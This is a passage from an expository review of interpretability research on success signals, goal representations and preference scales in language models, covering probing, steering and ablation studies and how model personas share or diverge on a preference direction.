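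The signal thus seems to reflect confidence in what the model is already doing, so, like the chosen-value neurons in the OFC, it can't be the input to the choice. It can also be misleading. When researchers asked the trained copies to use their favoured word in variable names, which had no bearing on whether the code would work, the copies wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they did after upward steering.

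### Succeeding and having an objective

A signal that tracks whether a system is succeeding doesn't show what the system is trying to achieve. Suppose one chess program plays to win and another plays to lose, and each has a 90% chance of getting the result it pursues. A unit that tracked this chance would read 0.9 in both programs, although their objectives are opposite. Goal-progress cells in mice have the same limitation.

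A success signal could still help an inspector work out the objective. If a chess program's signal rose whenever its queen was in danger, the program would probably be playing to lose. In the maze experiment, training changed which emoji went with which end of the axis, so the axis carried some information about what the model had learned to treat as success. But the inspector would have to think of the right situations to test, and irrelevant features such as a favoured word could distort the reading.

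In *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical assessment of evidence for pleasure and displeasure in language models, Williams (2026) also distinguishes estimating success from feeling. A chess player can calmly follow how well a game is going, and people often grow more anxious as they get closer to a goal. So even a reliable success signal would not show that a model has anything like pleasure or distress.

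Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for information about the goal itself. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and a marked goal square, and had it move one step at a time. They could decode a rough map from the model's hidden states, including the positions of the agent and the goal. The hidden states held more of this map and of the model's longer-term plan before it reasoned about its next move than afterwards, when they mostly held information about the next step.

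The model's actions were broadly consistent with the decoded maps. This doesn't establish that the model used the goal information in the form the decoder found, especially as the decoder had to be nonlinear. The prompt also gave the goal's location, so the finding shows that the model retained an instruction, not that it had an objective of its own. Researchers could test whether the decoded location affects behaviour by altering it and checking whether the model heads for the new square.

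Keys, as well as the marked goal, influenced the model's route. When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up on 17% of runs. Of the moves that didn't take it efficiently towards the goal, 75% went towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key on 67.3% of runs. Someone who decoded only the marked goal's location would not have predicted that useless keys would affect the route.

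### Fitting a scale to a model's choices

Another approach starts from preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked language models to choose between pairs of hypothetical states of the world and fitted a utility to each state. Later studies used a version in which each option has an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent choices:

P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

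Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If A has a utility of 1, B has 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose A about 92% of the time. If B's utility were 0.8, the model should choose A only 61% of the time.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this method to conversations. They showed each model pairs of transcripts, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which experience had made it happier or less sad. The fitted utilities predicted 84.6% of the choices. Williams reports that probes trained on the hidden states of twelve models predicted 82.9%. Choices between bundles of experiences also suggested that the utilities captured how much better one experience was than another, not just which was better.

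These probes show that the models contain information about the preferences, but Ren and colleagues didn't steer along the directions they found. A probe could predict a dislike of abusive conversations by detecting insults, even if the model had no general scale for comparing abuse with boring office work.

In a separate behavioural test, the researchers gave models a command that ended a conversation. The models tended to use it more in conversations with low utility, though this tendency was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams suggests that a model might instead have learned which topics are inappropriate, and that this could lead it both to end a conversation and to say later that the conversation had made it sad.

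### Steering choices between tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) added the missing intervention in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks ranged from mathematics and fiction to harmful requests. They fitted utilities to the choices and trained a linear probe to predict those utilities. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87 when the tasks came from topics left out of the probe's training.

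The probe seems to detect more than a task's subject, since a similar probe on a separate text-encoding model did worse. When Gilg and colleagues added an instruction such as "you adore cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese also changed in step with the model's choices.

They then steered Gemma by adding the preference direction to the words of one task and subtracting it from the words of the other. If the probe reads 2 for task A and 3 for task B, adding 1 to A and subtracting 1 from B reverses the readings, and the model should switch to A. Across 150 pairs of tasks, the chance of choosing a given task rose from about 1% when they steered against it to about 99% when they steered towards it. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The researchers chose the range of steering strengths after seeing the results, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on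 that choice.

Removing the direction left 98–99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, which suggests that Gemma does not rely on this signal alone. Other directions may support the same choices, much as an animal with degenerate circuits can manage without one of them. After removing the direction, Gilg and colleagues trained a new probe, which still predicted utilities for familiar kinds of task but failed on new topics. The original direction was therefore the only one they found that generalized well.

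Removing one direction from a hidden state of 5,376 units may also be too small a change to matter, although removing a random direction altered between 4% and 25% of choices. Removing several preference directions at once would better test whether Gemma needs them.

The same steering method had little effect in Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, it changed the chance of choosing a task by at most 6 percentage points at the usual strengths, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering didn't help much. Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which may make it harder to steer. The probe's predictions were more accurate in Qwen than in Gemma, so an accurate probe doesn't guarantee control over behaviour.

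A further experiment suggests that once Gemma has chosen a task, it stores the choice at the marker that closes the user's turn. Gilg and colleagues ran each pair of tasks in both orders and copied the hidden state at that marker from one run into the other, which changed the model's choice in 57% of cases. In a smaller follow-up, copying changed about 84% of choices when both runs contained the same tasks, but only 31% when the other run contained unrelated tasks. The hidden state therefore seems to store both which task to do and whether it came first or second.

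### Which signals act as a currency

Williams asks whether any of these signals is a common currency in Sripada's mechanistic sense. To qualify, a signal would have to represent the options on a shared scale, and there would have to be evidence that the model uses that scale to choose. The table compares each study against these two requirements.

| Study | What the signal tracks | Separate reading for each option? | Does changing the signal change which option the model picks? |
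|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Chance of a correct answer | no | not tested |
| Han, Chalmers and Izmailov | How well things are going | no | not tested, but it changes refusal and backtracking |
| Jiang and colleagues | Whether the current approach will work | yes, for words | no |
| Ren and colleagues | Preferences between past conversations | yes | not tested |
| Gilg and colleagues | Preferences between tasks | yes | yes in Gemma, hardly at all in Qwen |

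Williams considers the results of Gilg and colleagues the strongest evidence so far of a currency that drives decisions. Because ablation had so little effect, he concludes that they found at most part of the mechanism.

The maze axis might act as a currency for the simpler decision of whether to continue or try something else. Backtracking would then begin when the reading on the axis fell below some threshold. Williams considers this possible but unproven, because Han, Chalmers and Izmailov found no separate values for the available moves.

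The axis might also serve as a currency for learning. During reward training, however, an outside program calculates the reward and uses it to adjust the model's connections, so the model doesn't need an internal reward signal to learn the maze. Williams notes that a model could still learn such a signal and use it to adapt during a conversation, but the maze study offers no evidence of this.

### One direction, several characters

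The preferences that Gilg and colleagues measured depend on the *persona*, or character, that the model adopts. They instructed Gemma to play six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a villain who enjoys cruelty. The villain's preferences were slightly opposed to the default assistant's, with a correlation of −0.15. A probe trained only on the assistant still weakly predicted the villain's preferences, with a correlation of +0.24. Steering along the assistant's direction controlled the choices of all six characters, raising the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95% on average.

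Different characters therefore seem to share a scale but place tasks at different points on it. The sharing is incomplete, because each probe's predictions leaned towards the preferences of the character the researchers had trained it on. The shared scale can't be the model's objective, since the assistant and the villain use it to pursue different things. To learn what the model will pursue, an inspector would need to know which character is active and how that character ranks the options.

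Characters created by further training may have less in common than those created by instructions. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to behave like a sadist and found that the assistant's probe no longer predicted its preferences (correlation −0.10). The sadist's probe did not predict the assistant's preferences either (+0.05). In a much smaller Llama model, however, a probe from the standard version still worked on versions trained to have other characters, including a malicious one. The models and the training differed, so it is unclear why the results conflict.

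Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found a similar mix of shared and separate codes for values in the everyday sense, such as benevolence and power. They compared the directions active when a model was told to express such a value with those active when it did so without being told. The two sets overlapped, but the part found only with instructions also made the model more obedient in unrelated tasks. A probe trained on a model that is following instructions could therefore pick up obedience along with the intended value.
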